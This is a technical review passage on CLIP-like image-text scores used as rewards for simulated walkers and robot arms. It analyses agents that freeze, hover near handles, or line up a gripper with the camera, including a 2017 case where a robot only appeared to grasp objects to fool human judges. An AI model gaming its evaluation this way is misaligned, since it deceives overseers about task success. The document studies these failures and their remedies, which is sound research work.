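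They scored single images as in VLM-RM, but with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They compared this with InternVideo2, a video-text model that encodes eight frames. The scores below are true rewards, rescaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 1 an expert. The policies were trained with TD3, a learning algorithm that tries to maximize the reward it is given without staying close to the behavior in the data.

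| Body and task | Single-image reward | Video reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| Walker, walking | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Walker, running | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Cheetah, running | −0.01 | 0.37 |
| Quadruped, standing | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Quadruped, walking | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Quadruped, running | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Stickman, standing | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Stickman, walking | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Stickman, running | 0.03 | 0.21 |

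With the same scorer, learner and data, the walker stood almost as well as an expert but hardly walked. Its walking score of 0.14 is about 173 raw points out of a possible 1,000, close to what a motionless walker would get. Under the DeepMind Control Suite's public code, an upright walker that doesn't move can earn up to a sixth of the maximum, or 167. This suggests that the walker froze but doesn't establish it, because a stooped walker that edged forward could earn the same score, and Mazzaglia and colleagues don't describe the motion.

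IQL and a modified TD3 both stay closer to the actions in the stored data than plain TD3 does, so they optimize the reward less aggressively. With the single-image reward, they scored 0.41 and 0.34 for walking, well above plain TD3's 0.14. With the video reward, they scored 0.40 and 0.44, while plain TD3 scored 0.88, which suggests that its low score on the single-image reward wasn't due to poor learning in general. The single-image reward seems instead to have led the agent away from walking that was already in the data, and the agent went further when the algorithm could follow the reward more freely.

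The pattern doesn't hold for every body. The stickman, a walker with arms, failed to stand with either reward, and scoring eight frames together gave the quadruped almost no advantage with TD3. When the quadruped learned inside a model of the environment, it scored 0.92 at walking with the video reward and 0.47 with the image reward, so the video reward could teach it to walk, but not with every learning method.

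A second study with SigLIP rewards is less informative. In *RLZero*, Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) trained a walker on "Walk like a human" and compared the body positions it reached with frames from a video generator. The TD3 agent scored 30, against 705 for their own method, which has an advantage on this measure because it imitates such frames. The video-based TD3 agent scored only 49. The walker's data came entirely from random exploration, which may have contained little walking to learn from. Lying down, a static pose, also scored low (117, against 524), so the study doesn't show that the problem is specific to motion.

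Neither study used CLIP itself, and Rocamonde and colleagues gave their humanoid only static poses to learn. Other researchers have tried CLIP rewards on hurdle running. For ordinary walking, the evidence in these studies comes from SigLIP, LIV and ViCLIP, which are related to CLIP but may score frames differently.

### Paying for changes in the score

An agent can collect a high score repeatedly by standing still, so an obvious remedy is to reward it only for changes in the score. *MineDojo* (2022) tried this in the video game Minecraft, with a scorer trained on pairs of gameplay videos and text. When the reward was the raw score, agents could learn to stare at the object they were supposed to reach without moving closer. Rewarding the difference between the current and previous scores worked better for static targets such as a portal. For moving creatures, a version of the raw score already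 worked well.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had worked out how to do this without changing what the best policy is. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, add the following to its ordinary task reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. A CLIP score can serve as the potential Φ because it assigns a number to each rendered state. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) says the classical guarantee requires a potential that does not change over time. A CLIP score meets this condition because CLIP's weights stay fixed throughout training.

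The discounted sum of the added rewards collapses. Over three steps it is

$$(\gamma\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+\gamma(\gamma\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+\gamma^2(\gamma\Phi_3-\Phi_2)=\gamma^3\Phi_3-\Phi_0$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over *T* steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the first and last states. An agent that passes through a high-scoring frame gets paid on the way in and pays it back on the way out.

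Holding a pose now gives a reward of (γ − 1)Φ per step, which is negative if Φ is positive. In the example, a humanoid frozen at 0.24 loses 0.0024 at every step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that the sign of this reward depends on where the potential's zero point is. With a negative potential, such as minus the distance to a goal, an agent gets a small bonus for standing still. Adding a constant to the potential can turn that bonus into a penalty without changing which policy is best, apart from a small effect when an episode runs out of time.

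When an episode ends, the final state's potential has been added to the reward, and no later step subtracts it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this potential must therefore be zero, or it could change the best policy. If a program cuts the episode off at a time limit and keeps the last frame's CLIP score as the potential, the agent still has a small reason to finish in a pose that scores well.

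The table continues the example with the same invented scores. Both bodies start with a score of 0.20. After 300 steps, the walking body is back at 0.20, while the other is still frozen and scores 0.24.

| What the agent is paid over 300 steps | Frozen stride | Gait |
|---|---|---|
| The score, undiscounted | 72 | 66 |
| The score, discounted at γ = 0.99 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| The change in score, undiscounted | 0.04 | 0 |
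| Potential-based shaping, discounted | −0.188 | −0.190 |
| The same, with the final potential set to zero | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| Only the increases in score, undiscounted | 0.04 | 6 |

Undiscounted differences still give the frozen stride a higher total than the gait, because they reward ending in the best-scoring frame. If the episode lasted one step longer, the gait would also end on 0.24 and the two would tie. This does no harm for a portal in Minecraft, since the agent presumably has to go close to the portal to get the best-scoring view. For walking, it means that the frames before the last one have no effect on the total.

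Proper shaping reduces the frozen stride's discounted lead from 1.9 to 0.002, and setting the final potential to zero removes it. The gait then earns the same total as the frozen stride, and so does a humanoid that lies on the floor for 300 steps, provided it started in the same frame. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that, in tasks with a single rewarded goal, setting the final potential to zero gives all finite episodes that miss the goal the same return. With no task reward, every policy is equally good, so soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied actions, would only train the humanoid to move at random.

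Shaping becomes useful once another reward term favors walking. Suppose the simulator adds 0.01 for every step at walking speed, which totals 0.95 after discounting. This bonus is too small when added to the raw CLIP score, because the gait earns 21.9 and the frozen stride earns 22.8. When added to the shaped reward, it easily outweighs the 0.002 difference, so walking earns more. But someone has to write the speed reward, and CLIP rewards were meant to avoid that kind of work.

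Rewarding only increases in the score removes the incentive to freeze, but a humanoid can then earn as much by rocking in place as by walking. The walking gait earns 0.04 each time it returns to the long stride, 150 times in all, and rocking between the same two frames earns the same. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus of this kind in small grid mazes, where the potential measured the distance to a goal. They calculate that moving back and forth between two neighboring squares can earn about as much as reaching the goal. In 20 training runs with the bonus, no agent learned the task.

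Their experiments also show that shaping can leave the best policy unchanged and still train agents poorly. In mazes with lava, agents learned faster when the potential used the shortest walkable path. Straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. In another maze, some agents with a narrow view got stuck in loops and never learned, even though the shaping was correct and used the shortest path. A CLIP score that rises and falls irregularly on the way to a goal could likewise be a valid potential but guide the agent poorly.

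### Reward-Zero's formula and its walking robot

*Reward-Zero*, from March 2026, uses CLIP as a potential but doesn't use the shaping formula. Its potential combines two similarities:

$$\Phi(s) = 0.7\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{goal sentence}) - 0.3\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{first image})$$

The second term penalizes frames that resemble the start of the episode. This gives the agent a reason to leave its starting pose but not to keep moving, because a body frozen in a different pose avoids the penalty just as well.

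The reward itself is

$$R = r_{\text{base}} + \beta\,\sigma(\Phi)\,(1+\max(0,\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}))$$

$$\sigma(\Phi)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\Phi-\tau)}}$$

The function σ rises smoothly from near 0, when the potential is well below the threshold τ, to near 1, when it is well above. The paper gives defaults of τ = 0.7, *k* = 10 and β = 0.5, although it gives β = 0.1 as the default in its later experiments. The base reward can be either Φ or the difference Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁.

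Neither choice of base reward satisfies the invariance condition. If the base reward is Φ, the agent collects the score at every step and again has the full incentive to freeze. If it is the plain difference, the discount factor is missing, so the reward favors ending in a high-scoring frame. Either way, the second part of the formula rewards the agent at every step for being in a high-potential state, even when it stands still, and gives extra reward for increases in potential without penalizing decreases.

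*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that a potential may depend on states the agent has already visited, as long as the reward keeps the form γΦ(next) − Φ(current). The reference to the first image therefore doesn't break the condition. Reward-Zero could get the guarantee by using the same CLIP potential in the standard formula, with a final potential of zero.

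The bonus may have little effect in practice. Suppose, again with invented values, that a frame has a similarity of 0.24 to the sentence and 0.90 to the first image. The potential is then about −0.10, and the stated defaults give a bonus of less than 0.0002 per step. The threshold of 0.7 appears in the paper with an earlier version of the potential, which compares two pieces of text and can plausibly reach much higher values. If the researchers kept that threshold for images without rescaling the scores, nearly all the reward came from the base term.

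The evidence that the potential tracks progress comes from 24 frames. The researchers took four frames, at 0, 33, 66 and 100% completion, from each of six successful episodes across five simulated tasks. Of the 18 steps from one frame to the next, the score rose by more than a small threshold on 13 (72%). Random guessing would do that well about 5% of the time. The score rose from the first frame to the last in all six episodes, but it rose at every step in only two.

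All 24 frames show the task going well, so the benchmark can't test whether a frozen or wrong pose would outscore the correct one. That comparison determines whether an agent stops early. The benchmark does show where the potential is unreliable, as in the peg-insertion task. The peg is about 7 pixels long in the image that CLIP receives, so the score can hardly track its progress into the hole.

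The result closest to walking involves a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal C, which had to reach a target location, described by the sentence "The quadruped robot is at the target position". The researchers trained one agent on a hand-written reward that gives feedback at every step, and another on the same reward plus Reward-Zero, with the same learning algorithm settings. Over 2 million steps, the second agent had a higher success rate and a higher total reward. The CLIP scorer ran once every 25 steps by default, and running it every 50 steps gave slightly worse results.

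The robot has to walk to reach the target, but the sentence describes only the destination. A single frame can show that the robot has arrived, and it should then stand still. The hand-written reward also gave the robot a reason to move before CLIP contributed anything. The experiment supports adding a CLIP score to a working task reward, but it doesn't test whether the score alone could teach the robot to walk.

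## Robot arms that hover near the object without moving it

An agent learning to close a window directly controls only the robot arm, although the prompt describes the window, whereas a humanoid learning to kneel controls the body that the prompt describes. If the gripper goes to where it would be at the end of the task without moving the window, most of the image still matches a successful ending.

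Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, report two simulated arms that ended up hovering near the object without moving it. Their experiments use ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pushing a puck to a target. The simulator determines whether the arm has succeeded.

### Two grippers that never touched the handle

Fu and colleagues plotted each trained gripper's horizontal path next to an expert policy's path. In the window task, the expert moved to the handle, touched it and pushed it sideways. The trained gripper moved toward the window and stopped close to it without touching the handle.

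In the door task, the expert touched the handle and pulled the door open. The trained gripper moved to where it would have been after opening the door, without touching the handle. Fu and colleagues also describe this arm as stuck in the right-hand corner, far from the door, and report that it never completed the task during training. The two descriptions are compatible because the handle moves away from the frame as the door opens.

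Some details are unclear. The paper calls the window task "window-close", but the figure's caption describes the expert opening the window, and Fu and colleagues' project page calls the task "window-open". This discrepancy matters little because both tasks involve pushing a handle sideways. It matters more which model scored the frames and whether the agents also received a reward for success.

The scorer was almost certainly LIV, a version of CLIP further trained on demonstration videos. The paper's formula is the ordinary CLIP score, but Fu and colleagues state that they used LIV in all the experiments before a separate test with CLIP, and their released training scripts load LIV.

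It is less clear which reward the agent was trained on. In the main text, Fu and colleagues write that they used the score alone. In the caption, they describe a policy trained on the score plus a sparse task reward, which is 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise. The success rates they report, over five runs per task, narrow down the possibilities. All the agents in this table received the task reward and learned with soft actor-critic for a million steps.

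| Task | Task reward only | With LIV score | With CLIP score | FuRL with LIV | FuRL with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Open door | 50% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Close drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Insert peg | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
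| Push puck | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Reach a position | 60% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Close window | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Open window | 80% | 40% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Average | 37% | 28% | 38% | 76% | 70% |

Each run in this setting either succeeds or fails, so 60% means three runs out of five succeeded. Five runs can't produce the 50% listed for the door, so that entry may be wrong or come from a different number of runs. Agents trained on a similarity score with no task reward failed all ten tasks in every run, with or without goal-baseline regularization.

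No agent trained with both LIV and the task reward opened the door, so the door failure could have come from training with or without the task reward. Three of the five agents trained with the task reward closed the window, so the hovering gripper belonged either to one of the two that failed or to an agent trained on the LIV score alone.

The door failure may be specific to LIV. When Fu and colleagues replaced LIV with CLIP and kept the task reward, three of five agents opened the door. They don't describe what the other two agents did.

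### What a single frame leaves out

The last frame of a successful door opening shows the gripper in its final position and the door open. A hovering gripper can reach the same position by moving straight through empty air instead of following the curve of the door. Its last frame differs from the successful one only in that the door is still closed.

If moving the arm to its final place raises the CLIP score by 0.030 and opening the door raises it by another 0.005, the agent can get six-sevenths of the gain without touching the handle. The remaining seventh requires a precise grip and a long pull.

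LIV's extra training may have made this worse. In a video of someone opening a door, the hand and the door reach their final positions together. A model trained on such videos can learn to score a late hand position as progress, whether or not the door has moved. Fu and colleagues give a more general explanation, that Meta-World's images differ too much from the scorer's training images.

One experiment compared the scores of an expert, a policy that moved at random, and a policy trained for only 100,000 steps that never completed the task. Over 50 trajectories, the scores of the expert and the partly trained policy overlapped heavily. Some of the partly trained policy's frames, around steps 40 and 80, scored as high as the expert's frames at success, and sometimes higher. Even when an expert pressed a button correctly, the score rose and fell while the gripper steadily approached the goal.

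These comparisons show that the score is noisy, but they don't isolate the hovering frame. Scoring four images, one for each combination of arm position (starting or final) and door state (open or closed), would show how much of the reward comes from the arm alone. Fu and colleagues don't report such a test.

### When hovering earns more than finishing

Adding a task reward seems to solve the problem, since a hovering arm never receives it. Whether it does depends on how the reward pays for success. Let the reward at each step be

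$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \rho \times \text{score}$$

where ρ sets the weight of the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode lasts up to 500 steps and that a hovering arm scores 0.28 at every step. An arm that solves the task scores 0.26 per step and succeeds at step 100.

If success adds a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the solving arm receives 100 × 0.26ρ + 1 = 26ρ + 1, while the hovering arm receives 500 × 0.28ρ = 140ρ. Hovering yields more reward once ρ exceeds 1/114, or about 0.009. Most of the difference comes from the 400 steps of score that the solving arm misses by finishing. Even if the hovering frame scored only 0.20, less than the solving path, hovering would yield more once ρ exceeded about 0.014. An arm can therefore learn to hover even when the scorer ranks the frames correctly, if success ends the episode.

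If the episode instead continues after success, with a reward of 1 on each of the remaining 400 steps, an arm that solves the task receives 130ρ + 400. Hovering then yields more only when ρ exceeds 40.

| How success pays | Discount factor | Hovering | Solving | Hovering earns more when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, ending the episode | None | 140ρ | 26ρ + 1 | ρ > 0.009 |
| Once, ending the episode | 0.99 | 27.8ρ | 16.5ρ + 0.37 | ρ > 0.033 |
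| On every remaining step | None | 140ρ | 130ρ + 400 | ρ > 40 |
| On every remaining step | 0.99 | 27.8ρ | 25.8ρ + 35.9 | ρ > 18 |

FuRL keeps rewarding success until the episode ends. In the code that Fu and colleagues released, an episode continues after the first success, and the program checks for success again at each step. They set ρ to 0.05, so in the example hovering earns a total reward of 7 and solving the task earns 406.5.

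The code stores the task reward as success minus 1, so a successful step gets 0 and any other step gets −1. When episodes have equal length, this subtracts 500 from both totals and leaves the comparison unchanged. If success ended the episode, the subtraction would penalize each extra step of hovering by 1 and raise the undiscounted threshold from 0.009 to about 3.5.

The conclusion for FuRL doesn't depend on the invented scores. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so with ρ at 0.05 the CLIP rewards for any two frames differ by at most 0.1, which adds up to at most 50 over a whole episode. An arm that finishes before step 450 and keeps the task done therefore earns more than any hovering arm. With FuRL's discount factor of 0.99, the cutoff falls to roughly step 225, but an expert needs only about 80 steps.

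If the caption is right and the agents received the task reward, a better policy than hovering was available, but they never found it. Until an agent first succeeds, its task reward is the same at every step, so only the CLIP score distinguishes one action from another. That score can lead the gripper to a spot that scores well and keep it there, away from the handle, where it might have opened the door by accident. This is a failure of exploration that the scorer helped cause. It isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because the combined reward still ranks opening the door above hovering.

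If the main text is right, there was no task reward and ρ did not affect which policy was best. Even a slightly higher CLIP reward for the hovering frame would then make hovering the better policy. Potential-based shaping would remove the reward for staying in that frame, but without a task reward the agent would still have no reason to pull the handle.

Fu and colleagues also varied ρ on two tasks, opening a drawer and pressing a button. Large values usually did poorly, and small ones could make learning slower or less consistent. Since success outweighs the score over a wide range of ρ, large values probably hurt performance during exploration.

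### CLIP rewards in a second set of Meta-World tasks

In a larger test of CLIP itself, Luo and colleagues trained arms on ten Meta-World tasks with the largest CLIP model as the scorer, and compared it with TADPoLe, their reward from an image generator. They trained ten runs per task, each for 700,000 steps, with the same learning algorithm they had used for the humanoid and the dog. Every agent also received a sparse success signal multiplied by 2.

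| Task | CLIP score | TADPoLe |
|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Close door | 79.7% | 100% |
| Press button | 30.0% | 73.0% |
| Pull lever | 11.3% | 0% |
| Open drawer | 10.0% | 45.3% |
| Open window | 9.7% | 74.0% |
| Kick soccer ball into goal | 5.3% | 25.0% |
| Push coffee cup | 4.0% | 18.6% |
| Open door | 0% | 40.0% |
| Close window | 0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 25.0% | 50.6% |

Individual runs followed an all-or-nothing pattern that isn't visible in the averages. For the button, the CLIP agents' standard deviation was 45.8 points, the largest possible for an average of 30%, so three runs must have succeeded every time and seven never. By the same reasoning, exactly one run in ten learned to open the drawer. The figures for opening the window fit a single run that succeeded 97% of the time.

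The few agents that discovered how to press the button kept pressing it as training went on, which again suggests that the hovering was a failure of exploration. If the reward had favored hovering over finishing, these agents should have drifted back to hovering. This is weak evidence about tasks such as opening the door, where no CLIP agent succeeded.

Closing the drawer is easy even without CLIP. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, agents with only the task reward also closed it every time. Luo and colleagues don't report results for agents trained on the success signal alone, so CLIP may have raised or lowered their 25% average.

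The two closing tasks at the top of the table average 90%, and the other eight average 9%. This may be because an open drawer is in the space where the gripper has to end up, so the arm can't get there without pushing the drawer in. When the task is to open a drawer or door, the gripper ends in empty space, which it can reach without pulling the handle. Similarly, the arm can move to a soccer goal without the ball.

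A simpler explanation is that a clumsy arm often closes a drawer or door by bumping into it, while opening one requires getting hold of the handle and pulling in the right direction. Both explanations fit the closing tasks. Neither fits the button task very well, because the button also blocks the gripper's path and needs only a push, yet most CLIP agents failed to press it. The last bit of movement needed to press it presumably changes the camera image very little.

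The two studies report different results for CLIP on two tasks, opening a door and closing a window. With CLIP and a task reward, three of five agents succeeded at each task in the study by Fu and colleagues, while none of ten did in the study by Luo and colleagues. If the chance of success were the same in both studies, a split this uneven in Fu and colleagues' favor would occur about 2% of the time for each task.

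The weight of the CLIP score is one possible cause. If Luo and colleagues added the score without rescaling it, it counted ten times as much relative to success as it did in FuRL. A larger weight would draw the arm more strongly toward high-scoring frames and make it less likely to touch a handle by chance. The learning algorithms, CLIP models, prompts and training lengths probably all matter too, and no experiment has separated their effects.

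Like the CLIP reward, TADPoLe's reward comes from one frame at a time. With the same learner and success signal, four of TADPoLe's ten agents opened the door, so a frame-level reward can lead an arm to the handle at least some of the time. The use of single frames therefore can't by itself explain the CLIP failures.

### Getting to the first success

FuRL's remedy has two parts. One, called relay, adds a second agent that learns from the task reward alone. The two agents take turns controlling the arm within each episode, switching every 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps, and both learn from the shared experience. If the first agent gets stuck because of the score, the second takes over from there and may reach the handle by chance. The relay stops once training has collected 2,500 frames from successful attempts.

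Relay raised the average success rate with LIV from 28% to 54%, and the agent opened the door in four of five runs, up from none. Relay changes neither the scorer nor the weight of the score. This is the best evidence that the agents trained with both rewards failed at exploration, because the agent could open the door under the same reward once it had been shown how.

The other part, reward alignment, changes the score. Fu and colleagues leave LIV fixed and add a small trainable network after each of its two encoders. Once the arm has succeeded, they train these networks on pairs of frames with the loss

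$$\max(0,\; \text{score}_{\text{failed}} - \text{score}_{\text{successful}} + \delta)$$

With the margin δ set to 0.1, the loss is zero only when the frame from a successful attempt scores at least 0.1 higher than the frame from a failed one. Frames of a hovering gripper come from failed attempts, so this loss directly lowers their scores. A second loss of the same form trains the model to score later frames of a successful attempt higher than frames ten steps earlier.

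Before the first success there are no such pairs, so FuRL uses a picture of the finished task and ranks failed frames by how close their embeddings are to it. That picture also shows the arm in its final place, so the new networks could still learn to favor hovering then. Overall, though, the picture helped, raising FuRL's average from 70% to 76%.

With CLIP as the scorer, FuRL raised the average success rate from 38% to 70%. The largest gains were in pressing the button and opening the drawer, which each went from no successful runs to four of five. With LIV, agents trained without the relay failed completely at pressing the button and opening the door, and removing the alignment consistently made results worse.

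FuRL relies on the simulator's record of success as well as a sentence, since its alignment learns from that record. Fu and colleagues also tested a version without the pretrained image-text representations, which did worse than full FuRL but better than training on the task reward alone. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the new networks and the record of success.

No version of FuRL inserted the peg or completed pick-and-place. Both tasks require the arm to grasp an object and carry it, and neither agent in the relay seems to have done this by chance. When Fu and colleagues changed the goal position from episode to episode, FuRL's average success rate was 64.6%, against 49.8% for the task reward alone, but its success at pushing fell from 80% to 6%. They note that the arm sometimes hides the small goal or the object from the camera in the pushing task.

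### Rewarding the approach and the movement separately

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) divides each task into stages. Each stage has its own sentence and target picture, so an arm might first earn reward for reaching a handle and only then for moving it. The program advances to the next stage when the current frame closely matches the target picture. *MARVL* uses the same weight for the score as FuRL, 0.05, together with a sparse task reward.

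Within a stage, MARVL adjusts the image embedding much as goal-baseline regularization does. It keeps movement along the line from the starting picture to the target picture and shrinks everything else to a fifth of its size. This reduces noise from irrelevant changes in the image, but it can't by itself separate the arm from the object, because both move between the two pictures.

Zhou and colleagues also noticed that irrelevant actions often earn small positive scores, which an agent can pile up instead of making progress. They therefore pass the score through a steep threshold:

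$$r_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100(\text{score}-\theta)}}$$

The threshold θ is set so that 97% of the scores from the first 10,000 steps fall below it. A frame that scores 0.03 below θ earns a reward of about 0.05, and one that scores 0.03 above it earns about 0.95. This removes most of the reward for ordinary frames early in training. A frame that shows the arm hovering near the object would still earn nearly the full reward if it scored well above θ.

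MARVL's scorer is a CLIP model that Zhou and colleagues trained further on 500 Meta-World images taken from different camera angles, so its results aren't evidence about unmodified CLIP. On eight tasks, with five runs each, MARVL learned faster and succeeded more often than LIV, relay and FuRL. It matched agents trained on Meta-World's hand-written reward at pressing a button and closing a window, and outperformed them at pushing and at opening a door. Zhou and colleagues show these results as learning curves and ran FuRL with some different settings, so the curves can't be compared directly with FuRL's 76%.

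Without the stages, the agents still reached the same final success rate but took much longer, which suggests that stages mainly help the arm find the solution sooner. A stage for reaching the handle puts the gripper where an accidental push can count as success. Once the next stage begins, though, the arm could still let go and move to the final place alone, and a single frame would again fail to show the difference.

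The target pictures provide information that a sentence doesn't. Zhou and colleagues collected them by hand for the main experiments. They also tried having a language model write the stages and an image model draw the targets. This worked about as well on several tasks, but training was less consistent.

### Hiding the arm from the scorer

If the arm's position dominates the image, removing the arm from it should remove the reward for hovering. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made the robot transparent in the images for three Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, moving a soccer ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. They also started the gripper near the object and moved the camera so the object was clearly visible.

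Wang and colleagues compared their method with one that used the plain CLIP score as the only reward, with descriptions such as "The drawer is opened." It solved CartPole but struggled on all three Meta-World tasks and on three others with cloth, rope and water. Hovering for reward doesn't explain the Meta-World failures, because the arm was invisible and couldn't raise the score by hovering. They found that the CLIP score was noisy even along an expert's path, which suggests that CLIP had trouble judging the object as well. Hiding the arm also removes any guidance toward the handle, although starting close to the object should make up for some of that.

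Their own method uses a generative vision-language model, so its success is a separate kind of evidence. They showed Gemini-Pro two frames at a time and asked which one came closer to the goal. From up to 20,000 such comparisons per Meta-World task, they trained a reward network to give the preferred frame a higher value. For frames with rewards r₀ and r₁, the network's predicted probability that the second is better is

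$$P = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}}$$

This reward also judges one frame at a time, but it led to better results than the CLIP score on every task. Asking the same model to rate single frames from 0 to 1 worked less well. On the drawer task, the reward learned from those ratings stayed at zero throughout an expert's attempt, probably because most of the ratings were zero.

The comparisons were most accurate when one frame showed much more progress than the other. When two frames showed similar progress, the model more often chose the wrong one or labeled neither as better. The labels are therefore least reliable when the drawer has only just begun to move, which is when they are needed to correct hovering.

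## Positions that look right only from the camera

A camera flattens three dimensions into two, so a gripper well in front of its target can seem to touch it, and a leg hidden behind the torso could be in almost any position.

### One line of sight, one pixel

Put the camera at the origin, looking along the z axis. A point at (x, y, z) appears in the image at

$$(u, v) = \left(\frac{f x}{z},\ \frac{f y}{z}\right)$$

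where f is the focal length in pixels. Multiplying x, y and z by the same number leaves u and v unchanged, so every point on a line through the camera lands on the same pixel. A target 1.0 m from the camera and a gripper 0.8 m away on the same line coincide in the image, although they are 0.2 m apart. FetchReach, a simulated task in which a robot arm must bring its gripper to a target point, requires the gripper to be within 0.05 m. This gripper misses by four times that limit.

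Distance still affects how large an object looks. Suppose the camera has a 45-degree field of view and the image is 224 pixels wide, a common input size for CLIP. If a gripper 5 cm wide is 1.0 m from the camera, moving it 0.2 m sideways shifts it by 54 pixels. Moving it 0.2 m toward the camera widens it from about 13.5 pixels to 17. To detect the second movement, a scorer has to be sensitive to a difference of 3 or 4 pixels and have a reference for how wide the gripper should look. Occlusion doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the gripper can cover the target in the image whether it has reached the target or is only in front of it.

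### The gripper that fooled human judges

The best-known example comes from training on human judgments, four years before CLIP. OpenAI's 2017 blog post *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp items but learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

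Later writers sometimes credit the gripper to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper doesn't mention the gripper, but it explains the same training algorithm. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a network learned a reward from their choices. *RL-VLM-F* also learns a reward from pairwise comparisons, but people don't make them.

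In the paper's simulated-robot tasks, the reward network's inputs were measurements from the simulator instead of pixels. If the gripper experiment used the same design, those inputs were enough to distinguish a real grasp from a false one, but the network was trained on human labels to score them alike. The evaluators also watched video clips, so a short video from one fixed camera doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity.

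### A reaching arm trained on Gemma-3

In a 2025 course project at Stanford, three students tested whether an image-based reward would produce the same behavior in FetchReach. The reward came from Gemma-3, a generative vision-language model that generated a number from a rendered frame, so the results are not evidence about CLIP.

Before training any agent, the students compared Gemma-3's rewards with the negative of the true distance between gripper and target, so a good reward would give a correlation near 1. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper and target were side by side on a plane parallel to the image, but −0.2 when they lay along the camera's line of sight. For random positions it was only 0.1, so the reward reflected distance poorly in most of the space the arm could reach.

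They then trained an agent and recorded where the gripper ended up for 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final positions lay in a narrow corridor running from the camera through the target. The camera looked diagonally across the table, so moving along its line of sight changed both horizontal coordinates together. The gripper's errors in those coordinates had a correlation of 0.90. Only 7% of episodes succeeded. The write-up's discussion gives the success rate as 0%, but its conclusion repeats the 7%.

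The learning algorithm had solved FetchReach with the usual reward, which points to the Gemma-3 reward as the cause. The students blame the model's poor sense of depth, but their prompt is a simpler explanation. They asked the model for the negative of the distance in pixels between the gripper and the red target. They also told it that if the target wasn't visible, it must be behind the gripper, so the gripper was probably close. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would give the highest reward to a gripper anywhere on the camera's line of sight to the target. The experiment shows that an agent can find and use this loophole, but not whether Gemma-3 would have judged depth better if asked to.

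Depth probably doesn't account for all the failures either. The students give the corridor's standard deviation as 0.08, larger than the success limit of 0.05. If the errors were bell-shaped and equally large in both directions across the line of sight, only about 18% of the positions would have been within 0.05 of that line. Most of the others would have failed even with perfect depth.

To fix this, the students rendered half of their parallel training environments from the front and half from the side. Success rose to 41%, and the clustering along the camera's axis disappeared. In 95% of episodes, the gripper finished within 0.12 of the target, so most of the remaining failures were near misses. Training took about 35 hours, which limited the number of runs, so it is unclear how much these percentages would vary in a repeat experiment.

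The reason a second view helps is easiest to see if perspective is ignored. Let x and y be the gripper's sideways and vertical distances from the target in the front view, and z its distance in depth. The two rewards are then

$$R_{\text{front}} = -\sqrt{x^2+y^2}, \qquad R_{\text{side}} = -\sqrt{z^2+y^2}$$

The front camera's reward is at its maximum all along the line x = y = 0, but the average of the two cameras' rewards is highest only at the target. Each environment used a single camera, but a policy that can't tell which camera its reward comes from has to do well on the average of the two.

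### CLIP in the same project

The students expected that an arm trained on CLIP in FetchReach would exploit the camera too, but they didn't train one and said this needed testing. They did train CLIP agents in Minigrid, where a red triangle must reach a green square on a small grid, and in Taxi, where a cab must collect and deliver a passenger. The CLIP agents succeeded 0% of the time in both environments. Gemma-3, given example images with rewards, reached a success rate of 100% in Minigrid and 93% in Taxi.

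Both tasks use a flat map seen from above, so viewpoint can't explain these failures. In Minigrid, CLIP gave its highest score to the correct final state but scored every other position between about 0.53 and 0.58. The agent moved aimlessly, and the students concluded that the scores varied too little to guide it.

The way episodes end may have mattered more. Minigrid normally ends an episode when the agent reaches the goal. If the students kept that rule, wandering would bring more total reward than finishing, just as hovering can for a robot arm, even though CLIP ranked the goal first. Every route that avoided the goal would also bring almost the same reward, so the agent's movement would look aimless. Similar scores away from the goal don't by themselves make the task unlearnable, since the students had solved Minigrid with its built-in reward, which is given only for reaching the goal.

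### Poses that hold up only from the front

There seems to be no published case of an agent trained on unmodified CLIP that learned to exploit its camera, whether by hiding a limb, turning to face the lens or leaving the frame. The way researchers check their agents may partly explain this. A success test based on simulator coordinates would record a failure without showing its cause, and a person watching through the same camera as CLIP might not notice the failure.

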